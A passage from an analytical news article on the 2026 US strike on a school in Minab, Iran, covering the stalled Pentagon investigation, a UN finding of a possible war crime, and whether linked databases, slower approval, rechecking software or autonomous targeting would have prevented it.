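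The Decoder describes another check, target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. American doctrine makes it optional, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, is one of the few critics to speak under his own name. He said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

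### An investigation nobody has published

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that an American missile had hit the school, according to Bloomberg. Hürriyet Daily News reported in March that President Trump had first blamed Iran, later said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings. By then a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and a formal investigation was under way, a U.S. official told the broadcaster Michigan Public (2026). Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the inquiry to an Air Force general from outside his command. In July Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

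The general's findings reached Central Command in April. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post article citing CNN, reports that the command then needed more time because the mistakes went back years. It also reports that a second review had not begun as of early July. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts would normally go through all the available intelligence after a notable strike, but nobody had ordered them to.

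CNN's sources offered two explanations. One said that the agency's review could not run alongside an independent investigation. Another pointed to June 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. The agency's director later lost his job, and the source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat. The first, procedural explanation may be true, but it doesn't explain why, according to CNN's sources, Central Command also let only a few officers see what its staff had told the investigators while American forces were still choosing targets in Iran. Information about the error then stayed inside one headquarters, much as the analyst's remark had stayed inside one tool.

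In mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not appear until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing and that it had "no updates to announce". Officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Both houses of Congress had draft bills that would force its release. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion, so the Pentagon could delay release by continuing to call the report unfinished.

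The elections passed without a report. On 22 November 72news, a Russian site relaying The Atlantic, noted that the Pentagon had still not explained what caused the strike. No published report seems to have appeared by early December. The White House has added only that the inquiry continues and that "the United States does not target civilians".

### The United Nations' finding

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In a report to the Human Rights Council, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not met this duty and that the failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that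 the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require, and the finding is not legally binding.

The Pentagon declined to comment. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Her statement did not address what Central Command did to verify the target.

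If CNN's sources are right, the overridden warnings matter most under this rule, because an officer who has read that a record needs rechecking, and has the means to recheck it, has failed to take a feasible step rather than made a good-faith mistake.

### Would connected databases have stopped it?

Linking the analyst's tool to MIDB is the obvious repair, and it might have worked, but only if the link had brought the remark to someone deciding about the target and the remark had been specific enough to act on. A specific note can stop a strike that a general warning would not. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the sites with a new wall, a separate gate and a playground have passed to civilians. A strike on one would then have a 50 per cent chance of being right, far below the 95 per cent threshold that the sites with a general "out of date" label passed.

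The link would work best if a remark changed the status of the record itself. If it only attached a comment, that comment would have been one more item in the file in the last days of February, when commanders were already setting warnings aside. The link also depends on someone writing the remark. The reviewers after 2019 left no notes, and if the first analyst had been as incurious, even a perfect link would have had nothing to transmit.

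### Would slower approval?

A commander who spent another day considering the same record would have reached the same decision, because the record described a Revolutionary Guard facility. Extra time helps only if analysts spend it on new evidence. They very likely would have, since they were working down a list and ran out of time before reaching the fixed sites. This assumes that their superiors would not have used the extra days to add more targets, though CNN's sources describe leaders who kept pressing for more.

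The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and each extra week of preparation gave Iran more chance to notice and disperse them. But Central Command could have kept its date and postponed only the strikes on fixed sites whose records nobody had updated. A naval office might have emptied in the meantime, making a strike on it less useful. The analysts had already checked the launchers and aircraft, the targets for which surprise mattered most. Postponing the unchecked sites would probably have saved the school with little military loss. It would have required an officer willing to send up a shorter target list, but no new software.

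### Would software that rechecks records?

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for facts that would rule it out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it is one unnamed person's account, with no figures for how many records the software examined or how many of its alarms were false.

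The software could have caught the Minab error only if it had access to something newer than the record, such as the 2018 picture or the analyst's remarks. Public sources might have been enough, because the school operated openly. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps. Software is better than people at repeating such comparisons across hundreds of records.

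The alarm would then have had to stop the strike. If CNN's sources are right, the databases had already produced warnings and senior officers went ahead regardless. A new warning would have gone to the same officers, working to the same schedule. It would have been more likely to stop the strike if it had shown the picture of the playground, and more likely still if the target could not move forward until a named person had recorded why the alarm was wrong. Even then, if the tool had stopped 400 of 1,000 targets in the last week, someone would soon have raised its threshold.

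Palantir and the Pentagon could easily test whether the new functions would have saved the school. They have the target list as it stood on 27 February, with the original Minab entry, and could run the functions on it using only the data available that day, then count how many other sites the software flags. If the school is one of thirty flagged sites, the tool would very likely have saved it, but if it is one of six hundred, the outcome would have depended on whether anyone had time to review them.

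### Would letting the machine choose?

A system that selected and struck targets within preset limits would have used the same database entry. The building was listed as an enemy force's facility and was in an area the United States was attacking, so it fell within any ordinary limits. The system would have struck it, perhaps sooner. The case does not support the idea that removing people from the decision would have helped.

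An automated system has the advantage of applying its rules even in a hurry. A rule barring any fixed target whose record nobody had confirmed in the past year would have excluded the school on 28 February, whereas the commanders, according to CNN, persuaded themselves to disregard an equivalent warning. But the same commanders would have set the rule, and they could have extended the one-year limit to fifteen. They were under pressure to fill the target list, and a one-year limit would have removed a large part of it, since CNN's sources said that much of the first day's intelligence was over ten years old.

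The best argument for delegating decisions to machines, that people are sometimes too slow, hardly applies to Minab. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether a missile was coming at them. But the United States chose the day this war began, and if the target had really been a naval building, it would still have been there a week later.
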